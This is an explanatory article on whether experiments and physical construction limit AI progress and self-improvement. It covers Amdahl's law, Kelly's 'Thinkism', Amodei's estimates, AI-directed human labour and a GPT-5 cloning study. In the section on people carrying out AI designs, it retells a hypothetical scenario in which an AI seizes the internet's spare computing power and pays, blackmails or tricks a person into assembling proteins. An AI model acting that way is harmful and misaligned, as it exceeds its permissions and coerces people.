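# Whether building and testing in the physical world limit AI self-improvement

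## How a design loop works and where the physical world enters it

AI systems can produce a candidate drug or a solution to a problem in reactor physics within hours. Building the reactor or treating patients with the drug then takes months or years. Some writers on AI, including the essayist Kevin Kelly, argue that experiments and construction limit the pace of progress, so faster thinking alone brings modest gains. Others reply that people can carry out the designs, that better reasoning reduces the number of experiments needed, or that AI improves itself mainly through software, which requires little physical construction.

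In October 2026, for example, Google's model Gemini 4 Argon took a few hours to find new solutions for the magnetic fields in fusion reactors, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*. The problem dated from 1967. People verified each step, according to Qué!'s *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear intacta* (2026). All of that work was mathematics, and a power station that used such a field would still need magnets, a building and a long series of test runs.

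### One turn of the loop

A design loop is the cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and using the result to design the next version. A physical step is any part of that cycle in which people or machines have to move, make or observe matter, such as pouring concrete or treating a patient. The share of steps that are physical varies between loops, from almost all to hardly any.

Software design loops need the least physical work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the AI company repeats with every model it releases. Its model, Claude, receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup; by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled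 person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't carry over to real training runs. But every stage of the loop runs on existing computers, so nobody has to build anything physical between versions.

Engineers write a chip's circuit in software and simulate it. The physical steps, fabrication and bench testing, come next. A factory prints the design onto silicon wafers layer by layer over months, and engineers then package the chips, power them up and measure them. If they find a fault that the simulation missed, the corrected design has to go through the factory again.

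For a drug, building and testing take up a much larger share of the time. Ryu's *toward accelerating dmt cycle with ai* gives typical figures for one turn of the loop in which chemists refine a small molecule: 2 days to design it, 21 to synthesise and purify it, and 10 to test it on biochemical samples and cells. A molecule that survives many such turns goes on to trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists the US drug regulator's figures for how long these trials take. Phase 1, which looks at safety and dose, takes several months. Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, takes up to two years. Phase 3, which compares the drug with the alternatives in hundreds or thousands of patients, takes one to four years.

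A fusion reactor takes even more physical work, because physicists can test the whole design only once the machine is built. SPARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' experimental machine, needs 18 large D-shaped magnets of one type alone, and the company set up a factory to make its magnets, Power Magazine reports. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025) reports that HSX, NCSX and W7-X, three stellarators (fusion machines that hold hot plasma in a twisted magnetic field), all ran over budget and behind schedule. Their builders had great trouble making and assembling the curved coils to the required precision. NCSX was cancelled partway through manufacturing, so its designers never got to learn from a plasma in the machine.

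### Why physical steps take long

Five different things can hold up a physical step.

- Labour: technicians have to assemble SPARC's magnets.
- Equipment: a laboratory with one furnace can fire only as many samples as the furnace holds.
- Waiting time, meaning time that a process takes however skilled or numerous the people running it are: a study of a treatment's effect after three months lasts at least three months.
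- Missing information: nobody can look up what a new drug does over decades of use, because nobody has yet taken it for decades.
- Permission: ethics committees take 50 to 138 days on average to approve a study.

The figures for ethics committees come from *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025). For that paper, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues reviewed reports of AI speeding up research and then questioned eight senior biomedical researchers.

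It matters which of the five is at work because they have different remedies. Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, notes that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes new materials, attempted 58 target materials in 17 days, while an AI system whose experiments were computations completed 200 runs in half a day. Meyer writes that when equipment is the limit, the remedy is to buy more of it. Money does this fairly directly, and the company Periodic raised $300 million in September 2025 to build physical laboratories. But a laboratory that buys more crucibles still has to wait as long for each firing.

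Money buys labour too, but more slowly where the work takes skill, because a scientist needs years of training to work independently, as Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Blekhman also includes the many months that researchers wait for access to protected genomic data, which an institution could shorten by changing how it grants permission. AI can help with some of these delays without any physical work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using it to match patients to clinical trials, which would spare staff from searching through health records.

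People easily mistake a shortage of labour or equipment for waiting time. One researcher told Hebenstreit and colleagues that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time", but with enough nurses and clinics it would take much less. Another mentioned an experiment that measured an effect three months after an intervention, and more nurses would not shorten that wait.

### Two claims about speed

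Arguments about physical limits often treat two claims as one. The first is that physical steps slow the delivery of what people hope to get from AI, such as cures, power stations and factories. The second is that physical steps slow AI self-improvement, which here means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems.

One can accept the claim about the world and reject the claim about self-improvement. Anthropic does roughly this when it imagines AI systems that build their own successors. In that scenario, the pace of AI development depends entirely on the supply of computing power and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. Anthropic still expects bottlenecks to set the pace of life for most people, since no amount of intelligence can bring forward an election whose date a constitution sets. It also describes a future, which it considers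 unlikely, where AI progress itself stalls, perhaps because chip factories and power grids can't expand fast enough.

A slow cancer trial is therefore evidence for the claim about the world, but it doesn't by itself show how fast AI can improve. An argument from cancer trials against an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability once AI does AI research) also depends on the premise that AI research has to go through slow physical steps, such as building new chips and data centres. The software loop, in which AI improves through better algorithms, data and training on existing computers, would largely avoid those steps.

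The two claims are related, because if AI improved itself quickly in software, the resulting systems might find ways to shorten the physical steps elsewhere. Today's delays would then be a poor guide to future ones.

### Amdahl's law

Both sides use a piece of arithmetic from computer engineering. In the 1960s some engineers expected large gains from joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, objected that about 40% of the instructions in working programs were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Extra processors would not speed that part up, so effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name, as Saylor Academy teaches it, is

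$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

Here S is the speedup of the whole task (the old total time divided by the new), p is the fraction of the old time spent on the part being improved, and s is the factor by which that part becomes faster. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, takes as long as before. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

In a hypothetical project, each loop lasts ten months, with two spent on design, four on labour and four on waiting. If AI made the design instant, the loop would take eight months. The share of time removed, p, would be 0.2, and the speedup, S, would be 1/0.8, or 1.25. The table shows other cases.

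| Change to the loop | Design (months) | Labour (months) | Waiting (months) | Total (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| Instant design | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Instant design, labour four times faster | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Instant design and instant labour | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Making design infinitely faster, rather than ten times faster, saves about six more days. Speeding up labour saves far more time, and the time that remains is all waiting.

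Estimates that apply the law to real industries vary widely. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds up commercial aviation, where new aircraft need prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, regulators' approval and new production lines. That would limit the speedup to about 1.4 times, even with perfect AI. Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate a tenfold speedup for a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and 3 months of biological processes that cannot be sped up. Making the mental work 100 times faster cuts the project to 12.2 months, a threefold speedup. Also making the laboratory work 25 times faster cuts it to 3.6 months. The biological processes' share of the project rises from about 8% to 83%.

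Both cases use the same arithmetic, so the disagreement is about the inputs. A tenfold speedup is possible only if at least 90% of the original time can shrink. Duraisamy's 30% is a guess, and the three fixed months are an assumption about a hypothetical project. Some evidence supports the factors of 100 and 25, but it comes from the upper range of published results, often on single tasks under favourable conditions. Seven of the eight researchers questioned thought the 25-fold figure was too high for carrying out experiments.

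Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of steps, so applying it to a single turn of the loop misses any change in the number of turns. If better designs cut the number of turns a project needed from ten to five, the project would take half as long even though each turn took the same time as before. The value of p also changes over time. Amdahl remarked in the same paper that computer designers had so far overcome one obstacle after another.

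### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is how many projects finish per year. One team running the ten-month loop above finishes 1.2 projects a year. Ten teams, each with its own equipment, finish 12 projects a year, but every project still takes ten months. If AI makes design instant, latency falls to eight months and the ten teams finish 15 projects a year.

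Whether the extra teams help depends on how much the projects rely on one another's results. Five unrelated designs can go through the loop in parallel and all finish after ten months. With serial dependence, where each design depends on the result of the one before, the same five turns take 50 months, or 40 with instant design, no matter how many teams are added.

Reported laboratory speedups are often gains in throughput. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in 8 days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken 344 days, so the reported speedup was about 40-fold. But if the system ran 16 samples at a time, each batch took about four and a half hours, which is close to the half day a chemist needs for one experiment. Most of the gain came from running many samples at once and working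 through the night. This helps a lot with screening a long list of candidates, but much less when each experiment depends on the last.

Speeding up design may also fail to increase throughput. If the four months of waiting in the ten-month loop tie up the only test rig, the rig can complete at most three tests a year, however many designs it receives. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares drug development to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. The booth is mainly Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in the body. Running more trials at once would let more drugs through, but each drug would still take as long to test.

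Some people nevertheless care more about throughput than latency. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to work that people share with AI, cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl that people can use extra capacity to take on more work in the same time. A society that ran a thousand drug programmes instead of a hundred could end up with many more medicines, even if each took just as long.

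### People as builders and as supervisors

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person checks what an AI system proposes and can approve, correct or stop it. In a design loop, the person may have another job, which is to build and test the design. People who wind a magnet or give a patient an injection are needed for the manual work, even if everyone trusts the AI's judgement.

Supervisors can also slow the loop. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it, even though the loop involved no construction. *The Novelty Bottleneck* describes a related delay, in which AI agents take over the routine tasks but a person still has to think through the new decisions, and adding more agents doesn't make that person think faster. Of the five limits, a supervisor's approval falls under permission and a builder's work under labour. An organisation can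 drop a check by changing its rules, though that may be unwise, but it can't do without a builder unless it has a machine that can do the same job.

A-Lab has partly achieved that. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, its robots make materials and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments, an arrangement researchers call a "lab in the loop". Where no such machines exist, an AI system can still give people detailed instructions for doing the physical work (AI-directed human labour). A technician may also be free to refuse an instruction that looks dangerous, and would then be supervising the work as well as doing it.

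## The case that experiments and construction set the pace

Kevin Kelly made a well-known version of this case in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He was arguing against a story about the Singularity, a supposed moment when machines smarter than people improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. In the version Kelly quotes, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. It spends a few more hours working out how to design artificial proteins, then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier brings proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced devices.

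### Kelly's argument

Kelly accepts that someone will probably build a machine smarter than people, perhaps well before 2045. He expects "not much" to happen the next day, because he thinks people who predict more are confusing intelligence with work. He uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that solving a problem only takes thinking about it cleverly enough.

Kelly argues that an AI that had read every paper in biology still couldn't work out how cells age, because the papers lack the necessary observations. Nor could it study the records of past nuclear experiments and produce a working fusion reactor in a day. Somebody has to run more experiments to find out which hypotheses are right. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up the metabolism of the cell they want to study. Other experiments need enormous machines. Kelly writes that physicists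 a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

A computer can run a model of a cell much faster than the cell lives, but Kelly argues that people must still check the model against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. Suppose a simulation of ageing covers sixty years in an hour. Researchers could check its predictions about ordinary lives against the records of people who have already grown old. They would have no such records for a new drug, so they could not yet check its predictions about taking that drug for sixty years. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* makes a similar point about current AI. Coding agents can quickly set up simulations for a first test of an idea, and existing data can help them discard weak hypotheses, but simulations are often crude approximations of the physical process.

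Kelly's argument is a good objection to the two-day story, which allowed time for laboratories to make the proteins and a courier to deliver them, but in which the proteins worked at the first attempt. Even so, if the AI had needed twenty attempts at two days each, it would have finished in 40 days, which is still very fast. Kelly gives no way of telling whether a problem needs twenty attempts or two thousand. He grants that AI will speed up science, hopefully by a lot, but doesn't estimate how much. His argument rules out instant cures but leaves open whether they would take five years or a hundred.

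### Amodei's estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to estimate how much the physical world would limit a powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Millions of copies run at once, and they can operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to do.

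He thinks two extreme predictions about such a system are wrong. One is that it would transform the world within seconds or days, which ignores the time needed to build hardware and run biological experiments. The other is that it would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit progress. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

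To find a position between the two, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, he suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task once other things are in short supply (the "marginal returns to intelligence"). He lists five factors that could run short:

- Speed of the outside world: cells, animals, hardware and people all respond at their own pace.
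- Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about ten days.
- Constraints from humans: people have laws and habits, and an AI that respected them would not run harmful experiments.
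- Physical laws: a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

Experiments often build on earlier ones, so delays from the slow pace of the outside world add up. Amodei concludes that a large project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

But he expects most of these limits to loosen with time. AI might develop a cell experiment to replace one on live animals, help design a bigger accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. Physical laws would not change. In Amdahl's formula, the share of the work that AI can speed up would start small and grow.

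Amodei guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He bases this on his view that more than half of that progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR as part of their immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. And since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue them in parallel.

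Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be at least as fast a rate. The difference is the time that sequential experiments take. If a discovery needs five six-month rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before, it takes two and a half years, however many teams work on it. Over ten years, four such discoveries could follow one another, and thousands of teams could be doing the same in parallel. A century of progress in one year would require a great many experiments and instruments to work the first time.

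These figures are guesses, as Amodei acknowledges. *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) takes a "cautiously ambivalent" view of such forecasts. One weakness is that Amodei reasons from discoveries that succeeded. In hindsight, someone could have tried CRISPR earlier, but in 1990 it would have been one of many plausible ideas, and researchers would have had to test the others too. How much time AI saves therefore depends on how well it can pick the good ideas before anyone tests them.

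### Aircraft, cars and hospitals

Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, sorts the things that hold up a research or engineering project into deep thinking, routine work, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and verification, which includes regulation. AI mainly speeds up the thinking and the routine work. He guesses that these make up 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could make progress there ten times faster. His guess for commercial aviation is 30%, which gives the limit of about 1.4 times mentioned earlier. Drugs and materials fall in between.

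Events since then fit the ordering, though they don't confirm the percentages. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI has solved several open problems in mathematics, while drug discovery and experimental biology have not sped up nearly as much.

But the aviation example mixes two kinds of delay. Building a prototype and flying it for thousands of hours slows the design loop, because engineers need the results before they can improve the design. Duraisamy also counts retraining pilots and replacing fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. These steps delay the benefits to passengers, but engineers can learn from the first few aircraft long before airlines have replaced their fleets.

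In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and spreading those products through the economy. They argue that each stage has its own "speed limits", and they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

Their main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, which learns games such as chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produces better data, and engineers use the data to improve the software. For cars, the process took more than two decades. Companies could expand their road tests only a little at a time because a car that fails can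 kill someone, whereas a lost game of chess is harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a failure that supports Kelly's point about checking models against reality. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. More computing power would not have exposed this mistake, although checking the inputs more carefully might have.

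Other delays come from organisations. Much of what a company knows is in its employees' heads, so an AI system has to learn it separately in each workplace. Factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them, and the gains took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity figures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in research that requires experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy. Societies probably won't allow such experiments to multiply quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they shouldn't.

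A later essay from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, keeps the argument about economic effects. Companies still have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation before a new AI capability affects jobs. One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that AI spreads slowly in areas where safety matters, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this slow spread to play down AI's eventual impact. The objection is fair up to a point, since electricity also spread slowly but still changed almost every industry.

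### What scientists report

The evidence so far has been examples and guesses, but in September 2026 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published measurements. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined three sources: about 15 million anonymised conversations with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 AI models built for particular scientific tasks, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They matched all three to one list of scientific tasks to compare what people use AI for with where scientists say their work gets stuck.

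The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to the summary in DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), 24% named physical experiments and data collection as the biggest constraint on their research, rising to 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. That was the most common answer, but about three quarters of the scientists named something else.

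Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to check a predicted protein function by experiment, making the protein and testing it in a living system.

These answers are good evidence of where scientists feel held up, but weaker evidence that AI or physical work caused the delay. A laboratory's backlog might grow because it lost a technician or a grant, and the survey had no comparison group without AI. The scientists came from online panels, which Hall notes may have attracted people who use AI more often than average. "Downstream" can cover checking code as well as running experiments. A scientist who names experiments as the bottleneck may lack staff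 or equipment, or may be waiting for cells to grow.

A growing backlog doesn't mean that discovery has slowed, either. DeepTech深科技 describes a hypothetical research group that used to propose 10 ideas a month and test 8. With AI, it proposes 100 and tests 10, so its backlog grows by 90 ideas a month even though it runs 25% more tests than before. Whether the untested ideas matter depends on how good they are. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't measure their quality, but he suspects that many are worth considering.

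Usage logs don't depend on people's memory, but they show what scientists use AI for rather than what limits their research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. This fits the idea that AI currently helps most with desk work, although chatbot logs would show little of what happens in a laboratory anyway. A stronger test would record when a team first proposed each hypothesis, ran the experiment and got an answer, and then compare projects with and without AI.

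### Whether these limits slow AI's own improvement

The authors rely on different limits, and only some of them say much about AI research.

| Author | Limits the argument relies on | View of AI improving itself |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Waiting time, equipment, missing information | Doubts a runaway, but gives no example from AI research |
| Amodei | Waiting time, missing information, permission | Expects it, with less effect on the world than people might imagine |
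| Duraisamy | Equipment, missing information, permission | Thinks it might open ways round physical limits |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Permission, missing information, slow change in organisations | Expect gradual automation; their main argument doesn't depend on it |

Kelly's essay relies mostly on waiting time, which is the hardest part of his argument to apply to AI. AI researchers do need experiments, since nobody can tell by thought alone whether a new training method will work. That part of Kelly's case against thinkism applies to AI too. But those experiments are mostly runs on computers, and their pace doesn't depend on a cell's metabolism. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can complete the whole loop digitally, though they still need computing power and good data.

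Amodei puts the limit outside AI research. In a footnote, he writes that AI will probably help build better AI and will keep getting smarter quickly, but that shortages of other things will then limit what the extra intelligence achieves. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) starts from a similar assumption, that AI does nearly every computer-based scientific task better and more cheaply than people. According to the paper, the remaining constraints would be choosing what to study, physical evidence, validation, trust and institutional authority. These could all slow science without slowing the improvement of AI itself.

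Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss limits on AI methods themselves, pointing out that inadequate hardware, especially a lack of suitable graphics chips, partly held back neural networks in the past and that computing costs still matter. Hardware is a physical limit on AI progress, but they don't estimate how much it would slow AI systems doing the research themselves. They also blame researchers for crowding around popular ideas, a problem of judgement that AI could ease or worsen.

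Missing information could matter more. Duraisamy notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, does in seconds what used to take a whole PhD, but he guesses that producing its training data took about 100,000 PhD-years. He also says that AI learns best where its answers are easy to check and clearly right or wrong, as in chess. Narayanan, in slides for the World Bank, argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, AI could improve quickly at mathematics and programming while remaining poor at predicting, say, which drugs will damage the liver. That would slow AI self-improvement only if building a better AI system required knowledge that comes from slow experiments.

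## The reply that people can carry out AI designs

An AI system without a body can still use email and payments to order parts, hire contractors, book time at a commercial laboratory and direct a technician. Many people who shape the physical world already work this way. An architect rarely lays bricks, and the head of a large laboratory may not have done an experiment by hand for years. People who make this reply can agree with Kelly that intelligence and work are different, but they add that billions of people can do the work and many will do it for pay.

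The reply could apply as soon as AI systems are good at planning, explaining and managing, even if robots can't yet replace people.

### From mail-order proteins to the head of a laboratory

The story that Kelly attacked in The Technium relied on human labour from the start, because laboratory staff have to make the proteins and a courier has to deliver them. Kelly took the story from *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists among the works of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2002) announced that the essay had gone online.

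Someone also has to receive the vials and mix their contents. Yudkowsky (2008) included this person when he retold the story in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In that version, the AI finds someone on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or trick into doing it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that some laboratories already promised delivery within 72 hours.

An AI can hire people to carry out each attempt, but that doesn't reduce the number of attempts it needs. If the proteins don't work, the AI has to change the design and wait for another parcel.

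Amodei gives a less dramatic version. His imagined AI has no body, but it can do anything that a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. He uses this to answer biologists who say that AI can analyse their data but can't produce more or better data. He thinks they are picturing an analysis tool, whereas he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would run whole research projects, directing people as a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a laboratory) directs graduate students.

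The comparison makes the reply more plausible, because laboratory staff already follow instructions from people who do little of the bench work. It also suggests a limit, because an excellent principal investigator gets more out of a laboratory than a mediocre one but waits just as long for the same cells to grow.

### The tenfold estimate

Amodei doesn't say how much more physical work people could do under AI direction. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give a figure in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They use "industrial explosion" to mean a rapid rise in physical production once AI-controlled robots can build more robots and factories. They expect AI-directed human labour to come first, because it needs progress only in AI's thinking.

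They describe several ways in which AI could direct people:

- Live instruction: workers wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system watches what they do and advises them as they go.
- Better processes: the AI uses the recordings to find more efficient ways of running a whole factory or industry.
- Coordination: the AI follows everyone on a complicated project and adjusts the plan as the work proceeds. If one crew finishes late, for example, it could send the next crew elsewhere that day.

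Some of the equipment is already in use. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, an AI company records repair work with wearable sensors, though it does so to train robots rather than to instruct the wearers.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors:

| Source of the gain | Basis | Increase in output |
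|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average | About 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | People whose office jobs AI takes over move into physical work | About 2 times |
| All three together | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round | About 10 times |

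The factor for individual workers comes from studies of how much output varies between people. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation (a measure of the typical gap from the average) was a fifth of average output. A worker three standard deviations above the average would produce 1.6 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. In another study, the figure was 1.9 times. Using a factor of two therefore means assuming that AI advice can make the average worker at least as productive as the very best are now.

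David Manheim objected to the estimate's use of a bell curve. He argued that worker productivity may have a fat tail, meaning that a few people are many times better than average. If so, raising everyone to their level would bring a much larger gain than Davidson and Hadshar calculate. Benjamin Todd, who has reviewed the research on differences in productivity, replied that studies usually find something close to a bell curve, except in elite knowledge work. Manheim suspected that the tail doesn't show up in the measurements because, for instance, even a brilliant worker on an assembly line can't go faster than the line.

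Whichever of them is right about the curve, the gain also depends on why the best workers are better. An AI system could tell others to plan their day well and check things in the right order if that is what the best workers do, but advice will help less if the difference comes from steadier hands or twenty years of practice.

The factor of three for organisations is towards the upper end of its range. The studies that Davidson and Hadshar cite imply that a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average one. Some of that advantage comes from better machines, which an AI manager couldn't supply straight away. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using two standard deviations for organisations instead of the three they use for workers.

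The last factor, more manual workers, is the least certain. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce would not double even if every office worker switched. It might double in a rich country with many office workers, but many of them might prefer not to switch, and those who did would need training. With no new manual workers, and the low end of the ranges for workers and firms, the combined increase is 1.5 × 1.7, or about 2.5 times.

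Even the full tenfold gain would happen only once. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to reach natural limits, because a person can work only so efficiently, and they expect later growth to come from robots. They also think that regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect how quickly employers could introduce AI direction. As they acknowledge, more productive workers might also lose some of their freedom, since the system would have to watch their every movement to give live advice on it.

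They expect AI to start improving itself rapidly before any of this happens, so their estimate is mainly about how fast AI could change the rest of the world. It is relevant to AI self-improvement through the hardware loop, because people build the data centres, power plants and chip factories.

### GPT-5 and Red Queen Bio

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) describes a small real example of people carrying out an AI system's designs. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to improve a standard procedure called molecular cloning. In cloning, biologists join a gene to a loop of carrier DNA (assembly) and get bacteria to take up the loop (transformation). The bacteria then copy the loop as they multiply.

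The baseline was a widely sold assembly kit used in the ordinary way. For assembly, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants of the procedure in each of five rounds, 44 reactions in all. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to design the next round. Each round took a day or two. The scientists answered GPT-5's clarifying questions but gave it no ideas. For transformation, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single round, and the scientists kept the best.

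The best new assembly method raised efficiency 2.6-fold, and the best new transformation method raised it 36-fold. With both together, the scientists got 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA as with the baseline. They repeated the final comparison three times.

This is good evidence that an AI system can run a design loop with people carrying out the experiments. But the 79-fold gain is in the number of copies per unit of DNA, not in the speed of the work. Most of the gain came from concentrating the cells before adding the DNA, a simple change to the transformation step. Biologists usually avoid this because they consider the cells fragile. OpenAI doesn't expect the new assembly method to replace the simpler standard one for most purposes. Miles Wang, who worked on the project at OpenAI, said in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* that it was "not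 a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology" but was a novel improvement.

OpenAI compared GPT-5's methods with a standard procedure, not with what biologists would have tried in the same number of rounds. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 could find improvements, but not whether it found them faster than a person would have.

The scientists also checked whether the gains were due to luck. In the first screen, they measured each variant only once. When they retested the eight best assembly reactions, many showed smaller gains than before, and the one that held up best came from the fifth round. Without the retests, GPT-5 could not have told the lucky results from the real improvements.

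OpenAI chose cloning partly because the results come back quickly. At one or two days per round, five rounds take five to ten days. If each result had taken three months, five rounds would have taken 15 months, even if GPT-5 had designed every batch instantly and the scientists had never made a mistake.

### Skills that are hard to put into words

Red Queen Bio's scientists already knew how to handle cells and DNA. OpenAI and its partners also had a robot carry out one of the improved procedures. The robot got nearly the same relative improvement over the baseline as people did, but roughly a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI lists the finer points of handling cells by hand among the things the robot still has to match.

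Much of this is tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A technician may know by feel how gently to mix a sample, or see at a glance that a batch of cells is unhealthy. An AI system that directs people can't pass on such skills just by writing a good protocol.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far chatbots can make up for missing experience. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had done little or no laboratory work. The participants worked alone on biology tasks over eight weeks. A random half could use the internet, while the others could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance.

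So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The participants with chatbots also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which fits the idea that novices needed to see someone else do the work.

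Chatbots helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several AI models beat those without on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. Even when a person adds nothing to the computer work, they may still be essential for carrying out the physical experiments.

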